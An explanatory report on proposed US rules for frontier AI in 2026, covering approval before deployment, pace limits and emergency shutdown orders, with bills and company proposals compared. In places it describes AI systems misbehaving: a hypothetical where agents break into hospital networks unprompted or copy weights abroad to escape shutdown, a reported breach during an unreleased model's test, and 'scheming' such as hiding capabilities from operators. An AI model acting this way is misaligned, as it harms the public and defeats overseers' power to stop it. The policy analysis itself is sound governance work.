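# Approval before deployment, limits on the pace of AI development, and the problem of shutting an AI system down

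## What approval rules, pace limits and shutdown orders are

Approval rules, pace limits and emergency shutdown orders are proposed legal tools for controlling frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. An approval rule forbids a developer to deploy a model until an official body has cleared it. A pace limit caps how fast the models' abilities may grow, either directly or by restricting the inputs used to build them. An emergency shutdown order compels a company to restrict, suspend or stop an existing model.

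At the start of December 2026, the United States had no federal statute providing for approval rules, pace limits or shutdown orders for AI, though several bills were before Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious ones. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The states that have legislated require less. California and New York require developers to publish a safety plan and to assess and reduce risks, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by CSIS, a Washington research institute. Neither state requires developers to get approval before deployment.

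Federal officials have sometimes got similar results without a statute. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small preview at the government's request in the summer of 2026, until the Trump administration approved a broad launch. In June the government also forced Anthropic, the developer of Claude, to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, CNA reported in *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

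### From training to release

A model is a very large set of numbers, arranged in a fixed structure, that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. During training, a computer repeatedly runs data through the model, measures how far the output is from what it should have been, and adjusts the numbers slightly. The resulting numbers, called weights, are stored in ordinary computer files, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model.

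Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A slower computer can reach the same total by running for longer. One Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI data centres, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*). Many laws set their threshold at 10^26 operations, which would take roughly 10,000 of these chips a year at that speed.

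Most of this work has traditionally gone into one large run, pre-training, which gives the model its general knowledge and skill. In post-training, the developer trains the model further to follow instructions, refuse certain requests or use software tools. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can be worth as much as a fivefold to twentyfold increase in training compute. A test at the end of pre-training may therefore miss abilities that appear later.

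Inference means running a trained model to produce outputs or actions. Every chatbot reply is inference, and so is every step an agent takes. An agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as a browser or code, to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. Inference needs hardware, usually in a data centre. Shutting a model down means ending inference on every machine that holds a copy.

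In internal deployment, the developer's own staff use the model, often to write code and run experiments for the next one. When AI systems do that research and engineering themselves, it is called automated AI R&D. In external deployment, the developer makes the model available to customers or the public. The distinction matters because a model can do damage before anyone outside the company has access to it. For example, the breach of the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 began inside an OpenAI test of an unreleased model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026).

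In most external deployments, customers send requests over the internet to a model whose weights stay on machines that the developer owns or rents, so the developer can cut off one account or all of them. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download and run, and has no way to recall those copies.

### Where each instrument acts

An approval rule requires an AI system to pass a check before its developer can go further, and proposals place that check at different stages. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require clearance before release, while a House draft, the SAFE AI Act, would have government evaluators test models before internal deployment as well, as Hashim and colleagues describe. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would start earlier. His outline of 30 November 2026, which Common Dreams summarised in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for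 AI Slowdown*, includes risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model.

If approval is required only at release, the developer can use the model internally for as long as it likes. Requiring approval before training covers training and internal use too, but officials then have no model to test and must judge from forecasts and the developer's precautions.

A pace limit slows the move from one AI model to the next. It can restrict how much more capable the new model is, or restrict an input such as training compute. The SAFE AI Act draft would let the regulator do either, by imposing "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs". Amodei's outline includes a different kind of limit, a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help build its successor. This would slow the loop in which AI systems speed up AI research, but it would not limit the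 size of the next model.

A shutdown order can come at any point once a model exists, and it can be partial. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, lists steps milder than a full shutdown, including slowing inference, disabling one capability, suspending particular accounts and moving dependent operations to an earlier version. A company under such an order would also have to preserve the model's weights, so the model could run again later.

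How early in an AI system's development an order can apply depends on how the law is written. Broadband Breakfast notes that the bill covers systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not cover a model still inside the company. According to CNA, Anthropic's own draft bill treats development, deployment and internal use as separate activities, and allows only a federal judge, acting at the Commerce Department's request, to suspend any of them.

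### Whom the rules cover

Any such law has to define whom it covers before anyone knows what a given model can do. Legislators have mostly used measures that are available early, usually training compute. Heim and Koessler point out that a developer can estimate it before training starts, and that the company renting out the chips can confirm it without seeing trade secrets. They add that more compute has tended to produce more capable models, and that because compute is expensive, a high threshold spares small firms and university laboratories.

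Other laws and bills count the money directly, or combine the two. The European, Californian, New York and Michigan tests below are as CSIS describes them. The figures for Anthropic's framework come from a law firm's summary, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

| Law or proposal | Test for the model | Test for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, strictest tier | 10^25 operations, or designation by the European AI Office | None |
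| California S.B. 53 and New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | At least $500 million revenue in the previous year |
| Michigan H.B. 4668 (bill) | More than $5 million of compute | More than $100 million of compute on all its models in 12 months |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | More than $100 million of compute at U.S. cloud prices | At least $500 million revenue from such systems in the previous year |
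| Anthropic's framework (proposal) | "Very large" models | More than $500 million a year in AI revenue, or more than $1 billion a year in AI research spending |

The choice of computing threshold greatly affects how many models a rule covers. CSIS, using estimates by the research group Epoch AI, counts three models above 10^26 operations as of May 2026 and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. The European threshold of 10^25 therefore covers about eighteen models, and the Californian threshold of 10^26 covers three. The true figures are probably higher, since the three models above 10^26 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) all date from 2025, and developers of newer models seldom publish enough for outsiders to estimate the computation used.

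Fixed compute thresholds also become outdated. When Heim and Koessler wrote, training compute for leading models was growing about fourfold a year, fast enough to pass a threshold set at ten times their compute in about 20 months. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) still reported that no known model had crossed 10^26. Better algorithms have the opposite effect, because they let a developer reach the same ability with less compute and stay under the threshold. Governor Gavin Newsom raised a similar objection when he vetoed an earlier Californian bill, S.B. 1047, in 2024, warning that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could create "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialised ones became just as dangerous.

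Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) conclude in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that the law should cover large developers instead of particular models, much as financial regulation covers banks and insurers. They argue that a system's abilities increasingly depend on the software around the model and the computing power that runs it, which a count of training operations doesn't measure. But company-based tests that use revenue can miss a well-funded newcomer with almost no revenue, or a developer that gives its model weights away and earns little from them. The research-spending test in Anthropic's framework would cover the newcomer if it spent enough on research.

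None of these numbers measures danger, so *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) concludes that compute should not decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. Heim and Koessler likewise treat compute as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. A threshold determines who must apply for approval, but the decision to grant it has to depend on other evidence, chiefly tests of what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold.

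### One model under all three

Suppose a company with $2 billion a year in revenue from its AI models spends $300 million on compute to train a new one, Alder, with 3 × 10^26 operations. It passes every test in the table. Training ends in January, and the company's testers find that Alder is unusually good at finding flaws in widely used software. The approval rule in this imaginary country covers internal deployment, so the company's engineers may not use Alder until the regulator clears it. Government evaluators test the model for six weeks, ask for stronger safeguards against requests for attack code, and test again. In April the regulator clears Alder for internal and external use. Customers use it over the internet, and the weights stay on the company's servers.

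The company wants to train Alder 2 the following year with four times as much compute, but a pace limit allows only a doubling each year. It can build a smaller Alder 2 on schedule or wait another year to build the one it planned. Under a waiting period of the kind Amodei suggests, the company could build Alder 2 at the planned size, but for 90 days its engineers would have to work on it without Alder's help.

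In September, agents that customers have built on Alder begin breaking into hospital networks without being told to. The government orders the company to take the model offline. The company cuts off customers' access, stops running the model on its servers, keeps the weights for investigators and confirms that it has complied. Thousands of firms that used Alder for harmless work lose access the same afternoon, and some go back to an older model.

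If the company had published the weights, the order would have removed the model from the company's own servers but left every downloaded copy running. If an agent had copied the weights to a rented machine abroad, the company could have fully complied with the order without stopping the model. And if the break-ins had begun in February, during the government's tests, a shutdown law limited to products on the market might not have applied.

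### Why approval and caps need a power to stop

An approval rule forbids a company to release a model such as Alder without clearance. The rule has force only if somebody can take the model down after an unapproved release or penalize the release heavily enough to deter it. Fines may be enough for an ordinary breach, but they come late, and a company that expects to win a large market may treat them as a business expense. Clearance can also be a mistake. The evaluators examined Alder for only a few weeks, under conditions they chose, and a regulator that learns of a more serious problem in September needs a way to withdraw the clearance it granted in April.

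A cap likewise depends on someone being able to halt a training run that exceeds it, because once the run has finished, the weights exist whatever penalty follows. The SAFE AI Act seems to have been drafted with this in mind. Hashim and colleagues report that the power to issue emergency halting orders would begin almost at once, while most of the bill's other measures would wait 18 months. State legislatures have moved away from shutdown requirements. S.B. 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down fully, but CSIS finds no such duty in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York.

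The power to order a shutdown also depends on the other instruments, though less than they depend on it. An order works best if the developer has already built a way to shut the system down and the government knows which models exist and where they run. Licensing is one way to secure both. For an open-weight model, an order is sure to work only before the weights are published, so a government that wants to be able to stop such a model has to decide before release, which is in effect an approval decision.

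### Four positions

Supporters of government approval want developers to satisfy an official body before deploying a model. Their position depends on tests that can determine, before release, whether a model is safe enough.

Supporters of a limit on pace believe that approving models one at a time misses the larger danger, which is that AI abilities may grow faster than anyone can study them. They disagree about how much slowing is enough. Amodei wants a speed limit and calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable, while Common Dreams reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to outlaw superintelligent AI. A speed limit requires a measure of pace that outsiders can check and a way to hold rivals, including foreign ones, to the limit.

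Others would let developers release models freely and use the state's power only against those that turn out to be dangerous. This approach depends the most on being able to shut a system down. The AI system must not resist or evade being stopped, and someone has to be able to find every running copy. An official has to order the shutdown of a product that businesses and perhaps hospitals rely on, with incomplete evidence, and the company has to obey.

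Opponents of mandatory approval and pace limits argue that the lost innovation and the ground lost to China would outweigh the gains in safety. The Trump administration has leaned this way. CSIS describes a policy of removing rules seen as obstacles in the AI race, and WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that in September Trump dismissed the industry's calls for a slowdown. His administration did, however, hold back GPT-5.6. The opponents' case is stronger if tests reveal little or caps prove impossible to enforce, and weaker if a running model cannot reliably be stopped, because a mistaken release would then be permanent.

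## The case for government approval before deployment

Supporters of approval rules start from harms that can't be put right afterwards. A court can make a company pay for lost business or a leaked password, but it can't bring back people killed by an engineered virus. A developer that had lost control of an AI system might also be unable to carry out a court's order. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), the company's proposal for federal law, concentrates on four risks whose harms would be severe and "difficult to reverse": biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control of AI systems, and automated AI R&D, which could make the other three worse.

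In most industries, companies can sell products without prior government approval and face lawsuits later if those products cause harm. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that this approach fails in the worst cases, because a court ruling cannot undo a biological attack or a loss of control over an AI system.

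Fear of having to pay damages might still make a company careful in advance, but only up to the amount it can pay. Suppose a company worth $100 billion expects to earn $5 billion from releasing a model, and the release has a 1 in 100 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, twice the company's gain, so the release is bad for the public. But the company can lose no more than the $100 billion it is worth, so its own expected loss is $1 billion and the release looks profitable. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

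Competition adds to the pressure to release models quickly, since a developer that spends another month testing a model may lose customers to one that doesn't. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says that in the past two years the top three companies have all weakened or sidestepped their safety promises, and that no outside rule prevented it.

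A check before release is worthwhile if p × q × H is greater than C, where p is the chance that the release would cause a catastrophe, q is the chance that the check would catch the problem and stop the release, H is the harm that no later action could avert, and C is the cost of the check, including the benefits people lose while they wait. H is smaller if officials can reliably stop a model that is already running. In the example above, a check would be worth up to $2 billion per release if it caught one dangerous model in five, and nothing if it caught none. These figures are invented, and nobody has a good estimate of p for a real model.

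Some proposals go well beyond the narrow rule that this argument supports. *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026), from Rep. Pramila Jayapal's office, also argues that AI harms spread too fast for later enforcement and that fines neither repair nor deter them. But the harms it lists include commercial surveillance and market dominance, and a government can fine a company for misusing personal data, or break up a dominant one, years later. The case for acting earlier on those harms therefore needs a basis other than irreversibility, and Jayapal bases hers on the market structure and profit motives that she believes drive them.

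Supporters also point to the government's interventions in 2026 over Anthropic's models and GPT-5.6, which ARI calls "a de facto frontier AI licensing scheme". They argue that if officials are going to decide on releases anyway, a statute would at least set published standards and let developers appeal. This is a good reason to regulate the government's power to intervene, but a weaker reason to examine every frontier model in advance, because a law could regulate emergency interventions without creating a routine check.

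### From the licensing calls of 2023 to the proposals of 2026

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that he favoured a new agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability, with the power to revoke licences. That September the subcommittee's leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, proposed a licensing system under an independent oversight body, but Congress did not enact one.

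Two years later the same senators introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), which would bar developers from releasing their most powerful models unless they took part in a testing programme at the Energy Department. Blumenthal complained of companies that "often lack basic due diligence and testing", according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a writer on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's governance team welcomed the bill as an institutional foundation that would keep the government informed about a fast-changing field. In June 2026 Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* showed no action on the bill since it was referred to committee on the day it was introduced. It lapses in January 2027 unless the current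 Congress passes it.

The leading laboratories published their own plans in the summer of 2026, starting with OpenAI's blueprint on 2 June and Anthropic's framework on 10 June. On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) found that all three wanted the United States to set the terms and the rules to cover only the most powerful models, but disagreed about whether the government should make the final decision. OpenAI had moved far from the licensing agency Altman described in 2023. Its blueprint would make a federal evaluation compulsory but let the developer decide whether to release the model.

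In October, Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington state, published the framework for a National AI Charter Act, which would require AI companies to get federal permission to exist and approval for their riskier products. The same month, Anthropic privately circulated a draft bill among congressional offices. In early November, Baker Botts still described the bill as an early draft and one of several competing proposals.

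None of this had become law by early December. Bipartisan talks in the Senate had stalled by late September, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). The Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections. In *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), the Associated Press expects them to try again in January, against a president who has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry.

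| Proposal | Who tests | Who can block a release |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | The Energy Department | The law bars release if a developer refuses to cooperate, whatever the test results |
| OpenAI's blueprint | A federal testing centre in the Commerce Department | No one; the developer decides |
| Anthropic's framework | The developer and an independent evaluator | An agency or a court, for listed violations |
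| Anthropic's draft bill | The developer and evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Hassabis's standards body | An industry-funded body | No one at first, because participation is voluntary |
| National AI Charter Act framework | Government facilities | Federal officials, who must approve each high-risk system |

### Whom the rule covers and what it tests

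The Hawley-Blumenthal bill covers any system trained with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of how much its developer earns. Anyone who "substantially modifies" such a system counts as a developer, so a small firm that retrained a large open-weight model could be subject to the programme. The Energy Secretary could propose a different definition, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution. This requirement protects developers from a regulator that keeps widening its own remit, but it also makes the threshold slow to correct as algorithms improve and dangerous models need less compute.

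Anthropic sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, ten times lower, but applies it only to companies that also meet its revenue or research-spending test. A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year, and Anthropic suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make more sense. OpenAI's blueprint would cover "the most capable" models but gives no numerical threshold. Khan points out that nobody can tell whether the rule would spare start-ups or shut them out until someone writes down the threshold and says who pays for compliance.

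The charter framework has the widest reach but is the least clear about which companies it covers. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that the framework does not define "AI company". Congress would have to approve the charter of any company worth $1 billion or more, and a new federal authority would charter smaller ones. Every charter would need renewal after ten years. A congressional vote on an individual company is an odd way to judge safety, since members would have to weigh technical evidence alongside jobs and political donations.

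A rule also has to specify what the examiners look for. They can measure dangerous capabilities, such as finding flaws in software, test how hard a model's safeguards are to bypass, or look for harmful behaviour that nobody requested. OpenAI's blueprint covers capabilities and safeguards in areas that include cyberattacks, biological and nuclear weapons, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of AI. Hassabis's proposed standards body would start by writing benchmarks for sensitive areas such as cybersecurity and biology, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026).

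The Hawley-Blumenthal bill has the longest list of harms. Its "adverse AI incidents" include loss of control, use as a weapon by foreign adversaries, threats to critical infrastructure, "scheming behavior" such as hiding capabilities from operators, and a significant erosion of civil liberties, competition or healthy labour markets. A laboratory test can show whether a model writes working attack code, but not how wages will change after millions of people start using it, so part of this list suits a programme that gathers information better than one that grants permission.

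Even the narrower lists include risks that scientists have no accepted way to measure. Khan observes that this is true of loss of control and recursive self-improvement, though OpenAI's plan depends on measuring both. Daniel Ho of Stanford, quoted in Biometric Update, supports testing before deployment but says it "is not enough", and also wants developers to report harmful incidents after deployment.

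### Who carries out the tests

Government testers have access to classified knowledge about weapons and don't depend on the developer for their income, but they are scarce. OpenAI would give the job to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre for AI. A House draft implied funding of about $100 million a year for CAISI. Khan thinks the main difficulty at that level of funding would be hiring, because the few people able to test frontier models can earn much more at the companies that build them.

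Anthropic would rely on private evaluators while the government builds its own capacity. Each covered developer would test its own models and regularly engage at least one outside evaluator. The evaluator would see the developer's unredacted risk report, have access to its most capable models and publish a review. Anthropic acknowledges that a mature supply of such evaluators does not yet exist, and that companies could choose the least demanding ones, a practice known as "evaluator shopping". Agencies could counter this by rating evaluators and assigning highly rated ones to developers at random.

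The later draft bill seems weaker on this point. According to CNA, laboratories could pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. That rules out a bonus for a favourable report, but a developer could still hire a different evaluator next time. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, has said the company is still working out how to prevent evaluator shopping.

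ARI and Khan both see a case for government testing, at least to begin with. ARI argues that the government must do the testing first because the private market is not ready, and should hand it over to approved private firms only gradually. Khan adds that private assessors are most useful when there are too many products for officials to examine. With about five frontier developers, direct government testing could be quicker to set up and more independent. Hassabis would have the industry pay for a common testing body. No developer would then pay its own evaluator directly, but the companies would still collectively fund the body that examines them.

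### Who has to prove what, and to whom

Who carries the burden of proof matters most when the evidence is thin, as it usually is for a new kind of risk. In that situation, a model stays off the market if the developer has to show that it is safe, but can be released if the government has to show that it is dangerous. The burden makes little difference when tests give a clear answer.

Jayapal's framework would require developers to demonstrate the safety of high-risk systems in isolated government facilities and receive federal approval before release. ARI would likewise require frontier models to pass an evaluation, with adequate safeguards wherever testers found dangerous capabilities. Senators have considered a milder version, in which the commerce secretary could request proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring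 AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Under that version, a model could still go on sale before anyone had examined it.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would require AI developers to participate in a testing programme and hand over what the Energy Secretary requests, which may include code, training data and weights. The Energy Department would then report the risks it found. The bill sets no passing standard and does not let the Secretary refuse a model that tests badly, but it is usually described as an approval rule. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) says it would require developers to submit their models "for testing and approval before deployment", and quotes Dean Ball, a critic at the Foundation for American Innovation, who calls it "a federally mandated veto point". Ball may still be right in practice, because the bill does not define when a developer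 has participated enough, and a Secretary who kept requesting material could keep a model waiting.

The penalty for breaking the rule is at least $1 million a day, or $365 million a year. That is under 2 percent of revenue for a developer that takes in $20 billion, so the minimum fine alone might not deter the largest firms, although Biometric Update considers it high enough to keep companies from treating it as a cost of doing business. The bill's more lasting effect might come from the plan that the Secretary would have to give Congress within 360 days, with recommendations on licensing and certification based on the test results.

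Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would evaluate a model and recommend safeguards but would not decide whether the model is deployed. The developer would publish the findings and explain its response. Khan calls this in practice "a well-funded government red team wired to a disclosure requirement" (a red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses). Khan sees value in not putting a single government censor between a company and its customers, but thinks the plan gives up the only point at which a release could be blocked. Publicity could well be enough when a model's safeguards are mediocre, but it would do little against a developer that was sure the evaluators were wrong, which is when an irreversible mistake is most likely.

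Amodei has compared frontier models to aeroplanes. Their release, he wrote in an essay that Coin Insider quotes, "should be blocked or reversed as a threat to public safety" if they fall short of high standards. Yet an aircraft maker must satisfy the regulator before a new type carries passengers, and Anthropic's framework contains no equivalent step. Under Anthropic's main option, an agency could act only after finding one of four violations:

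- The developer has not completed or published the required reports and evaluations.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had an interest in the outcome.
- The evaluator lacked the time or access to do the job properly.
- The developer's own assessment or the independent one found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with safeguards in place.

The remedies are fines, a ban on deploying further models until the developer corrects the violation, and, in extreme cases, restrictions on models already in use. One suggested protection against overreach would forbid the agency from acting on its own risk assessment. If both the developer and the evaluator missed a danger that government scientists could see, the agency would have no grounds to block the model.

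The draft bill of October 2026 sets stricter conditions for government intervention. CNA reports that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls. An evaluator who found such a risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing the assessment. The department could then ask a federal judge in the District of Columbia to suspend the model, and no other federal body could do so.

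Cimino has defended these choices in a statement, which Zvi reproduces and answers in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino says the draft follows existing procedures for urgent chemical and workplace dangers and takes its thresholds from California law. He thinks a court should protect against abuse of the power to halt a model, but that the bar must not be so high that officials never use it. Anthropic had recently experienced that power through its own suspension in June.

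Zvi, who writes a newsletter on AI, replies that workplace dangers are ordinary and officials can weigh harm against benefit, but a mistake with frontier AI might be permanent. He would have the government take the model down first and argue about it afterwards. He also objects that the laboratory chooses the evaluator, who may be the government's only source of information from inside the company.

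The word "imminent" may cause more trouble than the numbers. If a model helps amateurs make a virus, the risk is foreseeable on the day of release, but the attack might come a year later, and a judge could reasonably decide that it wasn't imminent. The 72-hour limit is also weak because it runs from the end of the assessment, so an evaluator who noticed the danger in the first week of a two-month review would not have to report it until the review was over. The provisions would work better for stopping a model in an emergency than for checking it before release. They also place the burden of proof on the government, while the comparison with aircraft implies that the developer should bear it.

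An agency could also have the power to order fixes to a model's safeguards, rather than only approve or block the model. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) reports that on 19 November Representative Lori Trahan, a cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill, outlined revisions that would let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards. Officials who doubt a model's safeguards might be more willing to order a fix than to block the model.

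### How long a review takes, and what happens when the model changes

Thirty days has become a common review period. The executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 calls on developers to submit frontier models voluntarily for a 30-day review, according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Hassabis would have laboratories share their models up to 30 days before release, and The Decoder adds that the evaluations would later become mandatory. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill sets no deadline.

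A deadline protects developers from a slow or hostile agency, but the law must also specify what happens when the agency misses it. Under OpenAI's blueprint, the developer may then release the model without penalty, even if the agency was late because it was short of staff. Khan objects that this makes the rule weakest when the agency is busiest, and suggests a limited extension instead. Under Anthropic's framework, by contrast, an evaluation without sufficient time counts as a violation.

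The workload depends heavily on how often models need a fresh review. If five developers each released four models a year and each review took six weeks, the reviews would take 120 weeks in total, a year's work for two or three teams. If each developer released monthly updates and every update needed the same review, the total would be 360 weeks, enough for seven teams. Exempting updates would reduce the work, but improvements after pre-training can make a model much more capable, and a developer can also make a model more dangerous by loosening its safeguards.

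Anthropic would require a new system card, a public report on a model's abilities and risks, when a model is materially more capable than any the developer has deployed before, or when the developer releases a model of similar ability with materially weaker safeguards. The safeguards test is sensible because weaker safeguards can make the same model more dangerous. The capability test has a gap, because a developer could make ten small improvements, none material compared with the previous version, and end up with a far more capable model that never needed a new report. Comparing each version with the last one that evaluators examined would close this gap. OpenAI also wants clear thresholds for re-evaluation but leaves them for others to set. Under Jayapal's framework, government officials and certified nonprofit groups could keep testing systems in use.

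Any of these schemes would take time to build, and Congress might remove existing protections in the meantime. OpenAI proposes making evaluation mandatory only once CAISI has the expertise and staff, but it also asks Congress to override state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that if Congress overrides the state laws before CAISI is ready, developers could operate for years with neither state rules nor a working federal evaluator.

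### Models that never leave the company

Perhaps the most serious objection to approval before release is that the greatest danger may come earlier. A developer has its most capable model for weeks or months before the public does, often with fewer restrictions. During that time, thieves can steal the weights, and a model with access to the company's own systems can do damage before it has any customers. A slow approval process could make the problem worse, because the company would have a strong reason to keep using the model while it waited. In a letter to Senate leaders that ARI (2026) published in September, advocacy and consumer groups therefore ask for more examination of models before both internal and external deployment.

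The Hawley-Blumenthal bill only partly covers this period. It defines deployment as giving access to a system "outside the custody of the developer", so its ban does not apply to internal use. But a company counts as a developer as soon as it takes steps to start a training run above the threshold, and from then on the Energy Secretary can request its code, data and weights. The department could therefore learn about a dangerous internal model but not forbid its use.

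OpenAI's compulsory evaluation also applies only before public release, though periodic outside assessments would cover "highly capable internal deployments". Hassabis's 30 days are counted back from release, and a developer may have been using the model for months by then. Jayapal's approval requirement applies at release too, but a company would have to comply with its charter continuously, and federal inspectors could trigger an emergency shutdown.

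Anthropic's position has changed. Its June framework would have developers include substantially riskier internal models in their six-monthly risk reports. According to Cimino, the October draft would let a court halt a laboratory's internal use of a dangerous model, and would require developers to report a model that broke containment and gained access to outside systems. Zvi, otherwise a severe critic of the draft, calls the power over internal use "a big improvement" and says it would have been politically impossible before the Hugging Face breach. But a court could use this power only after the company had started using the model internally. Of the proposals before Congress in 2026, the SAFE AI Act draft comes closest to closing the gap because it includes government tests before internal deployment.

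Even that rule might not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, which began during a test. Examiners have to run a model to learn what it can do, and a capable model may cause harm during the test. A rule that covered testing would have to set conditions for it, such as isolation from the internet and limits on the tools the model can use. Jayapal's isolated government facilities would provide some of that protection, but her framework requires them only for the tests before release. Developers run their own tests months earlier, on their own machines.

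## The case for limiting the pace of development

Supporters of a pace limit think a regulator could judge each model correctly and still fall behind, because much of the work that makes AI safer takes months or years. Researchers have to find out why a model misbehaves and check that a fix works. Developers have to protect their models' weights from theft. Hospitals and power companies have to repair the software flaws that a new model can find, and legislatures have to agree on laws.

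Automated AI R&D could leave researchers too little time to study each model before its successor arrives. Suppose they need three months to study a new model properly. If a new generation arrives every year, they finish long before the next one. If AI systems do most of the research and a generation arrives every two months, the successor is in use before the researchers have finished, and the model they are still checking may have helped build it.

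Nobody knows how close the industry is to fully automating AI research. Anthropic reported in June that its Claude models wrote most of the code merged into its codebase (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). But writing code is only part of research, and a company that writes it faster may still have to wait for chips or for experiments to finish. In Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, researchers at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, see evidence of rapid progress towards full automation, but consider it less clear how much automation would speed up AI development or how dangerous it would be.

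A company that accepts the argument still has little reason to slow down alone. In an invented example, five equal companies together create a 20 percent chance of catastrophe. If one slows down alone, the risk falls only to 18 percent, and that company loses half its customers to the others. If all five slow down together, the risk falls to 10 percent and none loses customers to a rival. Every company might prefer that outcome and still not slow down, because none can bring it about by itself. Economists call this a collective-action problem, and the experts Nolan interviewed describe the same problem among AI laboratories. They say the laboratories want neutral, government-backed rules that bind every company at once and a way to verify that the others are complying.

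### From the 2023 pause letter to the calls of 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The leading laboratories did not pause. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, still thinks a slowdown made little sense then, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or deceive people much. He likens studying them to learn about dangerous AI to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology.

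*Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, sets out four ways to get developers to pause together when tests show that a model has dangerous capabilities. In the weakest version, pausing is voluntary and depends on public pressure. Developers could instead agree among themselves to pause, or they could all use the same auditor and pause if any of their models failed its tests. In the strictest version, the law would require both the tests and the pause. The paper treats antitrust law as a particular obstacle, because an agreement among competitors to hold back products can look like a cartel.

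Calls to slow AI development returned in the summer of 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that on 9 July the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence (AI that surpasses people at practically every intellectual task) until 2040. On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind.

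The statement asks the U.S. government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that a slowdown would need, which it says the world lacks. It does not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many of the signatories don't want a pause but do want the option of one. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self improvement* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter from their official accounts, and that Altman told an interviewer the same day that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Signing committed nobody to a date or a limit, but it put senior people at rival companies on record as saying they might one day need outside help to slow down.

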